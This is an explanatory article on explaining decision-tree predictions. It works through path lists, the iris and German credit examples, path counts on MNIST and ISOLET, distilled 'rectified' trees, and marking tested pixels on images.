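# Explaining a decision tree's prediction by highlighting the features on its path

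## Decision trees and the path behind a prediction

A decision tree is a machine learning model that classifies an input by putting it through a chain of tests. Each test compares one feature of the input (a measured quantity, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel) with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. The chain ends at a leaf, which has no further test and gives the prediction. Trees have a reputation for being easy to explain because anyone can list the tests that led to a prediction.

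That chain of tests is the *path*, and a written version of it is a *path list*. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) argued that for pictures and speech, listing the path does little to explain the output, and they proposed colouring the tested pixels on the image instead. They called the coloured pixels "key pixels", though *path marks* is more descriptive. Whether such marks explain a prediction depends on what a path guarantees, which depends on how a tree works.

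### Growing a tree

Training starts with examples whose classes are already known. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives the standard procedure. All the examples begin at the root, the node where every input enters. The algorithm tries the possible thresholds for each feature. Each threshold splits the examples into a left group, with values at or below it, and a right group, with values above it. The algorithm keeps the feature and threshold that leave the two groups least mixed in class, makes each group a new node, and repeats the search at each node.

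"Least mixed" needs a number, and a common choice is the Gini impurity. If $p_k$ is the share of a node's examples that belong to class $k$, then

$$H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)=1-\sum_k p_k^2 .$$

This is the chance that two random draws from the node, with the first example put back before the second draw, give different classes. It is 0 when every example has the same class. To score a test that divides $n$ examples into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$, the algorithm averages the impurities of the two groups, weighted by size:

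$$G=\frac{n_L}{n}H_L+\frac{n_R}{n}H_R .$$

The lowest $G$ wins, which is the same as the largest drop in impurity.

scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* has a tree small enough to check by hand. Its training data are 112 iris flowers of three species, with four measurements each: the length and width of the petals and of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath them. The developers capped the tree at three leaves, which leaves room for just two tests.

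| Node | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root: all flowers | 37 | 34 | 41 | 0.665 |
| Petal width ≤ 0.80 cm (leaf) | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Petal width > 0.80 cm | 0 | 34 | 41 | 0.496 |
| … and petal length ≤ 4.95 cm (leaf) | 0 | 33 | 3 | 0.153 |
| … and petal length > 4.95 cm (leaf) | 0 | 1 | 38 | 0.050 |

The first test sends every setosa flower to the left and all the others to the right. The left group is pure, but the right group still holds two species in similar numbers, so the score of the split is $\frac{37}{112}\cdot 0+\frac{75}{112}\cdot 0.496=0.332$, half the impurity at the root. The second test separates most of the remaining flowers and lowers the weighted average impurity over the three leaves to 0.067.

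Without a cap, the tree keeps splitting each node until the node is pure or has too few examples to split further. Bai and colleagues set that limit at five. Each leaf predicts the most common class among its training examples and uses each class's share of those examples as its probability.

The procedure is greedy because it takes the best test at each node and never revisits that choice, even if a worse first test would have allowed better ones later. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, so practical software uses the greedy procedure instead. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small variations in the training data can produce a completely different tree. A path therefore belongs to one tree, and a tree grown from a slightly different sample might reach the same prediction through other features.

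### Reading a prediction

The first flower in the iris test set has petals 2.4 cm wide and 5.1 cm long. Its width is above 0.80, so it goes right at the root. Its length is above 4.95, so it goes right again, and it lands in a leaf where 38 of the 39 training flowers are virginica. The tree predicts virginica. The whole path fits on one line:

$$(\text{petal width}>0.80)\ \wedge\ (\text{petal length}>4.95)\ \rightarrow\ \text{virginica}.$$

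The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and a statement that joins conditions this way is a conjunction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give the general form. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the class that the tree assigns to an input $x$, and $S_i$ for the values of feature $i$ that the path allows. If the leaf at the end of the path predicts class $c$, then for every possible input $x$

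$$\bigwedge_{i\ \text{on the path}}(x_i\in S_i)\ \rightarrow\ \kappa(x)=c .$$

The statement also covers inputs that nobody has measured yet, because it is a fact about the tree's structure and needs no further data.

A path can test the same feature more than once. Another small iris tree in the scikit-learn manual first compares petal width with 0.80 and then, for the wider petals, with 1.75. If a flower's petals are wider than 0.80 but no wider than 1.75, the two tests merge into a single condition, $0.80<\text{petal width}\le 1.75$. To merge tests on a feature, we intersect the sets of values they allow. Each threshold test allows everything on one side of a point, so the result is always an interval, and the list for a path of any length needs only one line per feature. Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, show this narrowing by drawing every node that tests a given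 feature on the same scale. For a single input, their software marks the input's value with an orange wedge and the threshold with a black one, so the reader can see which way the input goes at each node.

Merging can also reveal errors in a tree. If the intersection for some feature is empty, no input can ever take that path. In a sound tree every input fits exactly one path, but Izza and colleagues point to published trees with paths that no input can take, and to others where some inputs fit no path.

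A *sufficient set* is a set of an input's features whose values determine the tree's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The features tested on an input's path always form a sufficient set. If a second input has the same values for these features, every test on the path has the same outcome for both inputs, so both reach the same leaf and receive the same prediction.

For the iris flower above, petal width and petal length are a sufficient set, since the tree would still predict virginica if the sepals were any other size. The conjunction gives slightly more than the definition requires, because petal width can take any value above 0.80, not just 2.4.

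All four measurements together are also a sufficient set, trivially, because nothing remains to vary. A path is informative because it usually tests far fewer features than the input has, though it may still include tests that the prediction does not need. The path guarantees only the tree's prediction, which may differ from the flower's actual species. One of the 39 training flowers in that leaf was a versicolor, and the path guarantees a prediction of virginica for it too.

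### Two paths from a credit tree

Path lists look best on data like the German credit dataset, a standard test case that describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 features and labels each a good or bad credit risk. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, a later paper by much the same group, use this dataset to argue that their trees are interpretable. They train the trees partly on the output probabilities of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. An input still follows definite tests from root to leaf, so its path can be read like one in an ordinary decision tree.

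They pick out two paths. Put as conjunctions, with their wording in place of thresholds, the paths are:

- no checking account ∧ no other instalment plans ∧ no exorbitant credit amount → good credit
- a checking account ∧ a long credit duration → bad credit

These lists work as explanations for reasons that have little to do with trees. They are short enough to remember, and each line names something that a loan officer or an applicant already understands and can look up. An applicant who has a second instalment plan can see at once that the first path does not apply. Nobody has to study the rest of the tree, which can be large. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary tree on this dataset has 114 leaves, and their own trees have 68 or 93, depending on the model each was distilled from.

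A clear path is not evidence of a good prediction, though. Li and colleagues report that the ordinary tree classifies 68.4 percent of unseen customers correctly and their better version 73.4 percent. The dataset holds 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, so a rule that called everybody a good risk would be right about 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary tree. Each of that tree's mistakes still comes with a path list as clear as the two above.

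### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A complete path list is faithful almost by definition, since it lists the tests that the computer ran. Li and colleagues appeal to plausibility when they defend the credit tree. They reason that we can expect a person with very little debt to have good credit, and that a bad rating makes sense for people with checking accounts and long loans.

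The credit example shows how much the two can differ, because the labels on its data are unreliable. The commonly used version is *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. It records the state of a customer's checking account as one of four codes, and its documentation gives the fourth as "no checking account". If that label were right, having no checking account would, oddly, be a strong sign that a customer is a good risk. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 88.3 percent of customers without a checking account are good risks, compared with only half of those whose account is overdrawn.

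The more likely explanation is a mistake in the documentation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, reports "severe errors" in the older version's coding. Its corrected code table lists "no checking account" as the first code, not the fourth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the older documentation also reverses the coding for foreign workers, which makes it appear that fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany are German.

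Li and colleagues probably relied on the old labels. If so, the customers on their good-credit path do have checking accounts. The tree is unaffected because it tests for a code, and a path list written in codes would still be faithful. The list in words is unfaithful because it misnames what the tree tested, yet it seemed reasonable to the people who published it. People can nearly always find a story that makes a short list of familiar features sound sensible, so plausibility alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

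The credit amount has a milder form of the same problem. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the amounts, recorded in Deutsche Mark, were transformed in an unknown way that preserves their order. A threshold still separates larger loans from smaller ones, but its value is not an actual loan amount.

### MNIST and ISOLET

Two other datasets are a much harder test for path lists. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Li and colleagues use 60,000 of its images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so an input has 784 features, one grey level per pixel, and the tree has to choose among 10 classes, the digits 0 to 9. ISOLET consists of 7,797 recordings of people saying the names of letters. Each recording is represented by 617 numbers computed from the sound, and there are 26 classes, one for each letter.

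| Dataset | Features | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 2 | 1,000 |
| ISOLET | 617 | 26 | 7,797 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |

The algorithm still chooses tests by impurity, a path is still a conjunction, and its features are still a sufficient set. But a line of the path list for a handwritten digit would now read something like "pixel 406 is at most 127". Counting along the rows from the top left, pixel 406 is the fourteenth pixel in the fifteenth row, close to the middle of the image. A person can find it on the picture, but it has no meaning of its own comparable to "other instalment plans". A number computed from a recording has neither such a meaning nor a position on a picture.

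## Checking whether a listed path is enough for images and speech

A path list for a handwritten digit is faithful but may tell a reader very little. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the number of paths, because with pictures and speech "a single category will have a large number of different decision paths". They argue this in one sentence, without measurements, but their tables contain enough numbers to check it, as do the tables in the 2020 paper by Li and colleagues.

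The argument runs two things together. A class can have hundreds of paths, but an input has exactly one. Someone who asks why the tree called this image a 7 needs only the path that this image took. The other paths that end in "7" played no part in the prediction, and it makes no difference to the answer whether there are three of them or three hundred. Someone who asks what the tree counts as a 7 in general does need them all, because the complete rule joins them with "or", written $\vee$:

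$$\kappa(x)=7\ \leftrightarrow\ P_1(x)\vee P_2(x)\vee\dots\vee P_m(x).$$

Here $P_j(x)$ is the conjunction of the tests on the $j$-th path that ends in 7.

An explanation of one prediction is *local*, and an explanation of the whole model is *global*. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) compares their sizes for trees whose nodes apply a more flexible function than a single threshold, but the comparison also holds for ordinary trees. The size of a local explanation is limited by the tree's depth, which is the length of its longest path, while the size of a global explanation depends on the number of testing nodes, which can reach $2^d-1$ in a tree of depth $d$. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of rules. A tree yields one rule per leaf, but checking a single input never takes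 more conditions than the depth.

The number of paths per class is a fact about global explanation, but Bai and colleagues use it to criticize a local one. A weaker version of their argument holds. If the 7s are spread over hundreds of paths, studying the path of one 7 prepares the reader only for the few others that take the same path. The next 7 may share the first few tests and then depend on quite different pixels. That would be a real drawback, but it may not be specific to images and speech.

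### Counting the paths

A tree starts as a single leaf, and every split turns one leaf into a testing node with two new leaves below it. Each split therefore adds two nodes and raises the number of leaves by one. A tree with $L$ leaves has $N=2L-1$ nodes in all, so

$$L=\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

Bai and colleagues' ordinary tree for MNIST has 5,957 nodes. Of these, 2,979 are leaves, each with its own path, for an average of about 298 paths per digit. The distilled trees they recommend are only a little smaller, with 2,587 to 2,902 paths depending on the teacher.

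The number of leaves also gives a lower limit on the length of the paths. Imagine walking down from the root and tossing a coin at every node to choose left or right. The chance of ending at a particular leaf of depth $d_l$ is $2^{-d_l}$, and the walk has to end somewhere, so these chances add up to 1. The average depth of the leaves is smallest when all of them lie at the same depth, which gives

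$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l\ \ge\ \log_2 L .$$

For 2,979 leaves, the lower limit on the average path length is about 11.5 tests. This average counts every leaf equally, so if a large share of the images end in a few shallow leaves, the typical image has a shorter path. But greedy trees are rarely balanced, so the true average over leaves is probably higher than 11.5.

A dozen tests is more than specialists prefer. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* caps its trees at a depth of six because deeper trees would lose their interpretability. A tree of that depth has at most 64 leaves, or about six per digit. *Literati* (2026), on the same kind of tree, favors small trees for a similar reason, which is that they give a person a feasible chance of retracing a prediction by hand. The MNIST tree far exceeds these limits, but so do many trees grown on data that isn't high-dimensional.

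The table below lists the path counts of the ordinary trees alongside the size of each dataset. Bai and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the examples in each dataset except MNIST, for which we assume they used all 60,000 training images.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Paths | Paths per class | Training examples per path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 60,000 | 2,979 | 298 | 20.1 | 87.6% |
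| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 617 | 7,797 | 354 | 14 | 15.4 | 79.8% |
| LAND-COVER (aerial images) | 147 | 675 | 43 | 5 | 11.0 | 76.6% |
| CONNECT-4 (board positions) | 42 | 67,557 | 9,073 | 3,024 | 5.2 | 71.7% |
| German credit | 20 | 1,000 | 114 | 57 | 6.1 | 68.4% |
| LETTER (printed letters) | 15 | 20,000 | 1,383 | 53 | 10.1 | 85.7% |
| ADULT (census records) | 14 | 48,842 | 3,941 | 1,970 | 8.7 | 81.9% |
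| CMC (contraceptive choice) | 9 | 1,473 | 315 | 105 | 3.3 | 48.3% |

Some of the published node totals are even, which is impossible for a single binary tree, so they must be averages over the ten runs of each experiment rather than the sizes of particular trees.

The path counts weaken the claim about speech. ISOLET has only about 14 paths per letter, while ADULT, which predicts a person's income bracket from 14 features, has about 1,970 per class. Even the credit tree, the group's own example of an interpretable model, has four times as many paths per class as ISOLET. LETTER is the cleanest comparison because it has the same 26 classes as ISOLET. It describes each printed capital with 15 measurements, and its tree has nearly four times as many paths as the ISOLET tree, even though ISOLET has 617 features.

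The number of training examples predicts the number of paths much better than the number of features does. Bai and colleagues did not prune branches that contributed little, so a larger training set usually meant more splits and so more paths. MNIST has 87 times as many features as CMC, but only six times as many training examples per path (about 20, compared with about 3).

Much of the remaining variation is related to how hard the classes are to tell apart. When the features don't determine the class, the algorithm keeps splitting groups that differ only by chance. The CMC tree is wrong more often than it is right, and it has only about three training examples per path. A complicated rule also produces many paths, even without noise. In CONNECT-4, the class is the outcome of a Connect Four game under perfect play, which the board position fully determines. The tree still has 9,073 paths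 and gets more than a quarter of the positions wrong.

On the ADULT dataset, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary decision tree with one distilled from a random forest, a model that combines many trees. With the same people and features, the distilled tree had 1,122 paths instead of 3,941, and its accuracy was 86.2 percent instead of 81.9. More than two thirds of the ordinary tree's paths apparently fit noise in the training data.

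Li and colleagues use the number of paths to measure a tree's "overall interpretability". This is interpretability in the global sense, and the number of paths is a reasonable measure of it. They no longer make the claim about images and speech.

### Lines that mean nothing on their own

If path lists fail for images, the problem must be in the individual lines. A line about a pixel, unlike one about a customer's instalment plans, means little without the rest of the list. Ink at the centre of the image makes a 0 unlikely but is common in a 1, a 3 and an 8, so what a test on that pixel contributes depends on the other tests on the path.

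An invented list of three lines shows the difficulty:

$$(\text{pixel }406\le 127)\ \wedge\ (\text{pixel }211>127)\ \wedge\ (\text{pixel }570>127).$$

Dividing each number by 28 gives the pixel's row and column. The centre of the image is blank, with ink some way above it and more ink below it to the left. This begins to suggest a 0, but nobody could tell that from the list without doing the arithmetic. A real path in the MNIST tree has about four times as many lines, so the reader would have to place a dozen points on an imaginary grid and remember which of them had ink. The list is complete, but it doesn't show how the points are arranged, which is the only thing about them that a person could recognise.

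The numbers also look more exact than they are. Pen strokes in MNIST are usually several pixels wide, so pixel 406 and its neighbour 407 tend to be bright or dark together. A test on either of them divides the training images in nearly the same way, and the algorithm takes whichever scores slightly better. A reader who wonders why the tree tested 406 rather than 407 is looking for a reason that may not exist. (The same near-ties can move the marks when someone colours the pixels on the image.)

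The lines are even harder to interpret for ISOLET. According to its UCI Machine Learning Repository documentation, 150 people each spoke the name of every letter twice. The 617 features include spectral coefficients, which measure how much energy the sound has in different frequency bands, and contour features, which follow changes over time. Others describe the sonorant, which is the voiced and resonant part of the letter's name, or the sounds just before and after it. In the name of the letter S, for example, the vowel is the sonorant and the hiss comes after it.

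These measurements make sense to a phonetician. B, D and P share a vowel and differ mainly in the short consonant before it, so testing the sound before the sonorant is a reasonable way to separate them. A list could in principle identify such a test, but according to the documentation, the exact order of the features is unknown. Nobody can therefore tell which measurement a line such as "feature 412 is above 0.2" refers to, or where to mark it on a picture of the sound. Bai and colleagues mention speech when they state the problem, but they demonstrate their remedy only on digits.

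### One shape, many branches

Another weakness of pixels as features is that each one has a fixed position in the image. If someone writes the same digit a little further to the right, the ink falls on different pixels, and the image may fail a test that it passed before and so follow a different path through the tree.

Suppose each image is 28 pixels wide and is either blank or contains one vertical stroke, three pixels wide, which can stand anywhere. A tree can search for the stroke along a single row by testing column 3, then column 6 if column 3 is blank, and so on up to column 27. Wherever the stroke stands, it covers exactly one of those nine columns, so the tree is always right. But the tree has nine paths for one shape, and each path finds the ink at a different pixel.

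Suppose the class depends on two such strokes that can move independently, one in the upper half of the image and one in the lower half. The tree has to repeat the nine tests for the lower stroke under each of the nine possible positions of the upper one, so there are 81 paths for "both strokes present".

*Decision trees do not generalize to new variations* (Bengio, Delalleau and Simard, 2010) makes the general argument that a tree needs a great many training examples if the correct answer varies in many ways across the input space. A tree divides that space into separate regions, one per leaf, and its prediction in each region depends only on the training examples that fall there. It needs at least one example in a region to predict anything sensible, and the more the correct answer varies, the more regions it needs.

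For the two strokes, the training images could therefore include every position of each stroke and still leave out some of the 81 pairs. The tree can't infer a missing pair from the others, because what it learns about the lower stroke in one branch isn't used in other branches. Bengio and colleagues recommend forests or deeper models instead. In such a model, one part can respond to the upper stroke and another to the lower one, and the model can combine the two responses even for a pair that was absent from the training images. This is usually called a distributed representation.

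The extreme case is parity. Let an image have $d$ pixels, each black or white, and let its class be whether the number of white pixels is even or odd. If a leaf leaves even one pixel untested, changing that pixel changes the correct class but not the prediction, so the leaf is wrong on exactly half of the images that reach it. Only a leaf that tests all $d$ pixels can always be right, and it covers just one of the $2^d$ possible images. With $n$ training examples a tree can have at most $n$ such leaves, since each needs an example of its own. Its error over all images is therefore

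$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^d}\right).$$

With 20 pixels and 60,000 training images, the tree must be wrong at least 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Digits are much easier for a tree than parity. MNIST's makers centred every image, which removes most of the shifting, and a tree needs no new branch for a variation that leaves the tested pixels unchanged. Bai and colleagues' tree classifies 87.55 percent of new digits correctly, so it does generalise to unseen handwriting. The argument sets a limit on trees, but how close a given set of images comes to that limit has to be measured.

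Bai and colleagues give their own reason why their distilled trees remain less accurate than the neural networks that taught them: a tree cannot learn the spatial relationships among raw pixels. There is something in this. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the algorithm would grow the same tree with different pixel numbers, apart from ties. But the accuracies suggest that it explains only a small part of the gap:

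| Model | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 87.55% |
| Best distilled tree | 88.57% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.33% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.42% |
| VGG-11 | 99.49% |

A multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network in which every unit of the first layer takes in all the pixels. Like a tree, it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, yet it beats the ordinary tree by almost 11 percentage points. LeNet-5 and VGG-11, which are designed to use the layout of the image, add only about one point more. Most of the gap probably comes from how the models combine pixels. The perceptron combines evidence from all 784 pixels many times over, while a path in the tree uses perhaps a dozen.

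This part of Bai and colleagues' complaint is valid. With 298 paths per digit and 60,000 training images, an average path covers about 20 images. The features listed for a 7 therefore describe what a small group of similar-looking 7s have in common at a few pixels, not what makes an image a 7.

### How people read trees and rules

All of this assumes that longer lists and larger trees are harder to understand. Experiments with people mostly support this, with one exception.

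In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people the same kinds of problem as decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features. They measured accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three, and participants also voted them the easiest to use. The result is some evidence about trees as drawings, but the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats.

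The experiment also varied the size of the models. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that participants answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when the models were larger. Checking a logical statement against a model was also considerably harder than using the model to classify an example.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues then ran an experiment on trees alone, in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people classified animals with them, and 52 finished all the tasks, which included working out what would have to change for an animal to be put in another class.

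The depth of the leaf a person had to reach most strongly influenced how hard a question was to answer. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons between shallower and deeper questions. Deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of them, and people rated them significantly harder in 16. The number of leaves mattered less, and mainly when the question wasn't trivial. This fits the distinction between local and global explanation, because a person following one path can ignore most of the tree. But when people rated whole trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees.

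People classified correctly 97.6 percent of the time, and depth hardly affected their accuracy, although they were slower on long paths. Their answers about what would have to change were right only 87.7 percent of the time, with data-mining experts at 96 percent and students at 83 percent. Following a list is evidently easier than reasoning with it, and an explanation is supposed to support that reasoning.

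Two smaller results apply to pixels. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with meaningless ones by an average of 1.54, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. Meaningless names therefore reduced preference nearly as much as more than doubling the number of leaves, though each figure comes from a single question. Negated statements also slowed people down and led to more mistakes, and this effect was larger than that of depth. A path list for a digit is likely to contain many such statements, in the form of lines that amount to "no ink here".

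These numbers are not a reliable guide to the MNIST tree, which has about 270 times as many leaves as the largest tree in the experiment. Piltaver and colleagues also advise caution about large trees. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues later used trees to teach people to recognise suspected cancer cases that need further tests (*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*). They too found that people's understanding varied with the tree's characteristics, and they looked for a small set of rules that would teach enough without overloading the learner.

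*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) is the exception. It reports nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules that algorithms had learned in four subject areas. It found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the areas people weakly preferred longer ones.

This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because Fürnkranz and colleagues studied how plausible people find a rule. Huysmans and Piltaver tested something close to what Fürnkranz and colleagues call comprehensibility, which means that people make few mistakes when they apply a model. A rule can be tiresome to apply and still sound convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with known errors of judgment such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, although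 it can't be.

How convincing a path list seems is not a good measure of how faithful it is. A dozen conditions may persuade someone partly because there are so many, even if the person could not say what half of them contribute. A shorter list would be easier to follow but might be less convincing, even if it were equally faithful.

None of these experiments asked people to read a list of pixels or acoustic measurements, and nobody has measured how much worse a reader does with "pixel 406" than with "other instalment plans". The case against such lists therefore rests on the loss of names and positions, plus one survey question about meaningless names. People can, however, take in a pixel's place in the image at a glance, and Bai and colleagues propose showing that place instead of listing the pixel's number.

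## Marking the path's pixels on the image

To turn a path list into path marks, someone has to work out where each tested pixel lies and colour it. Bai and colleagues describe this in one sentence, but it is easy to spell out:

1. Run the image through the tree and note which nodes it passes on the way to its leaf.
2. Collect the number of the pixel that each of those nodes tests.
3. Remove duplicates, because a path can test the same pixel at two different thresholds.
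4. Colour the remaining pixels on the image.

The last step replaces each pixel's number with a dot at its place on the grid, so the reader doesn't have to calculate the position. Pixels 406, 211 and 570 from the invented list become dots at row 15, column 14; row 8, column 15; and row 21, column 10.

The procedure needs only the tree and the image. It uses no estimates or random sampling, so the same tree and image always give the same marks. A path of 12 tests colours at most 12 of the 784 pixels, about 1.5 percent of the image. The marked pixels are exactly those the tree tested to reach its prediction.

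### The rectified decision tree

Bai and colleagues' paper is mostly about growing a better decision tree, and it describes the marking procedure in a few lines near the end. The procedure would work on any tree that tests single pixels, but they demonstrated it on their own *rectified decision tree*, which is trained as the student in distillation. The training matters here because it determines which pixels the tree tests, and therefore which ones the procedure marks red.

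An ordinary tree learns from *hard labels*. The hard label of an image is a list with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. The teacher's output probabilities for the same image are its *soft label*. Bai and colleagues mix the two:

$$y_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\, y_{\text{hard}}+(1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{soft}} .$$

They choose the weight $\alpha$ by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At $\alpha=1$ the teacher has no influence, and the result is an ordinary decision tree.

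The mixed labels change two parts of the training. First, the share $p_k$ of class $k$ in a node is no longer a count of examples. It is the average of the $k$-th entries of their mixed labels, and it goes into the Gini formula as before:

$$p_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{\text{mixed},k}^{(j)} .$$

Second, the stopping rule needs a new definition of a pure node, because two images almost never have identical mixed labels. Bai and colleagues give each image a pseudo-category, the class with the largest entry in its mixed label, and call a node pure when all its images have the same pseudo-category. Each leaf averages the mixed labels of its training images and predicts the class with the highest average.

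Suppose a node holds five clear 7s and one image labelled 1 that looks like a 7. The teacher gives that image a probability of 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 1. With $\alpha=0.3$, its mixed label is 0.63 for 7 and 0.37 for 1, so its pseudo-category is 7. In an ordinary tree, the node has a Gini impurity of 0.278, and the algorithm searches for another pixel to separate the odd image from the rest. In the rectified tree, the impurity is 0.116, and splitting stops because all six images have the pseudo-category 7. The extra pixel would have been marked on every 7 that reached this node, although it served only to isolate one doubtful example.

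The teacher can't always overrule a label like this. If it gives probability $q_c$ to the labelled class and $q_r$ to its favourite rival, the rival wins only when

$$q_r-q_c>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

The left side is never more than 1, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, the original label never changes and the stopping rule is the same as in an ordinary tree. This fits some of the published results. With a random forest as teacher, the best $\alpha$ averaged 0.01 on the ADULT data, and the tree lost 72 percent of its paths. On LETTER, it averaged 0.9, and the tree lost only 4 percent. One exception is EEG, a dataset of brain recordings, where the best $\alpha$ averaged 0.24 and the tree gained a few paths.

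Bai and colleagues have another argument for soft labels, which is that hard labels make the impurity too coarse. If a node holds $N$ examples from $K$ classes, there are

$$\binom{N+K-1}{K-1}$$

ways to divide the examples among the classes, so the impurity can take at most that many values. For six images of digits, this gives 5,005. The real situation is much worse than their bound suggests, because the Gini impurity depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on which digit each group is. Six images allow just nine different values. Ties between pixels must therefore be common in small nodes near the leaves, and the software has to break them somehow. Soft labels break most of these ties with information from the teacher, which is an improvement if the teacher is right.

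### Where the soft labels come from

A model is usually overconfident about its training examples. It gives the known class a probability near 1, so the soft label contains hardly more information than the hard one. Bai and colleagues deal with this in one of two ways, depending on the teacher.

For forests and other groups of trees, they use repeated cross-validation. They randomly divide the training set into five parts, train the teacher on four of them and record its probabilities for the fifth, and do this for each part in turn. Every example then has a soft label from a teacher that was not trained on it. They do all this five times, with a new division each time, and average the results, so one set of soft labels requires training the teacher 25 times.

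For neural networks they use a *temperature*. A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities by

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The usual temperature is $T=1$. Bai and colleagues set it to 4, which makes the probabilities more even. If three classes have scores of 10, 6 and 2, their probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 at $T=1$. At $T=4$ they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the second and third probabilities are large enough to affect the impurity.

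Raising the temperature never changes the order of the classes. The network's top class therefore differs from the label only on training images that the network misclassifies, and a well-trained network misclassifies few of them. This may be why trees trained on the network's outputs are not much smaller than the ordinary tree.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy on MNIST | Tree's accuracy | Nodes in the tree |
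|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary tree) | – | 87.55% | 5,957 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.33% | 88.21% | 5,361 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.42% | 88.57% | 5,173 |
| VGG-11 | 99.49% | 88.53% | 5,803 |

The accuracies of the best rectified tree and its teacher, LeNet-5, differ by 10.85 percentage points, so the two models must disagree on at least 10.85 percent of the test images. The pixels marked along the tree's path explain only the tree's prediction, not LeNet-5's, even when the two models agree.

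### The demonstration on MNIST

Bai and colleagues picked three random images of each digit, thirty in all, and marked the pixels on each image's path in red. They acknowledge that they have no true decision path to compare the marks with. The tree's own path is known exactly, so they presumably mean a record of which pixels ought to matter. They describe the marked pixels as "almost the outline of the number" and conclude that the predictions are highly interpretable and deserve confidence.

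In discussing this demonstration, they report no count of the marks, no measure of how closely the marks follow the outline and no responses from readers, so their verdict is based on how the pictures looked to them. Their MNIST trees misclassify more than 11 percent of new digits. If the thirty images came from the test set, three or four of the predictions were probably wrong. The procedure marks the path to a wrong prediction in the same red as the path to a correct one.

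The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues contains no images with marked pixels. Its argument for interpretability is based on the two credit paths and the number of rules in each tree.

### What one colour leaves out

An invented example shows how much of a path the red marks preserve. The image below is a 7 on a 5-by-5 pixel grid, with grey levels from 0 (blank) to 255 (full ink).

```
230  250  250  240  210
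  0    0    0   60  240
  0    0   30  220   80
  0    0  190  120    0
  0   40  240   60   20
```

The tree uses four tests to distinguish the digits 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. An image that passes a test goes on to the next one, and an image that fails goes straight to a leaf.

| Test | Pixel | Condition | Value in this image | Prediction if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (top left corner) | above 90 | 230 | 1 |
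| 2 | 3 (middle of the top row) | above 127 | 250 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 (left end of the second row) | at most 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 (bottom right corner) | at most 30 | 20 | 2 |

The tests make sense for simple block digits. A 1 is a single stroke down the middle, so its corner is blank. A 4 is open at the top, a 0 has ink down its left side, and a 2 has a base line that runs into the bottom right corner. Our image meets all four conditions, and the tree predicts 7. The path marks, with R for red, are:

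```
R  .  R  .  .
R  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  R
```

Two of these pixels had to contain ink and the other two had to be nearly blank, but all four marks look the same. A solid red square also hides the grey level underneath, so the reader has to guess it from the neighbouring pixels. A dozen marks in one colour could represent any of $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations of required and forbidden ink.

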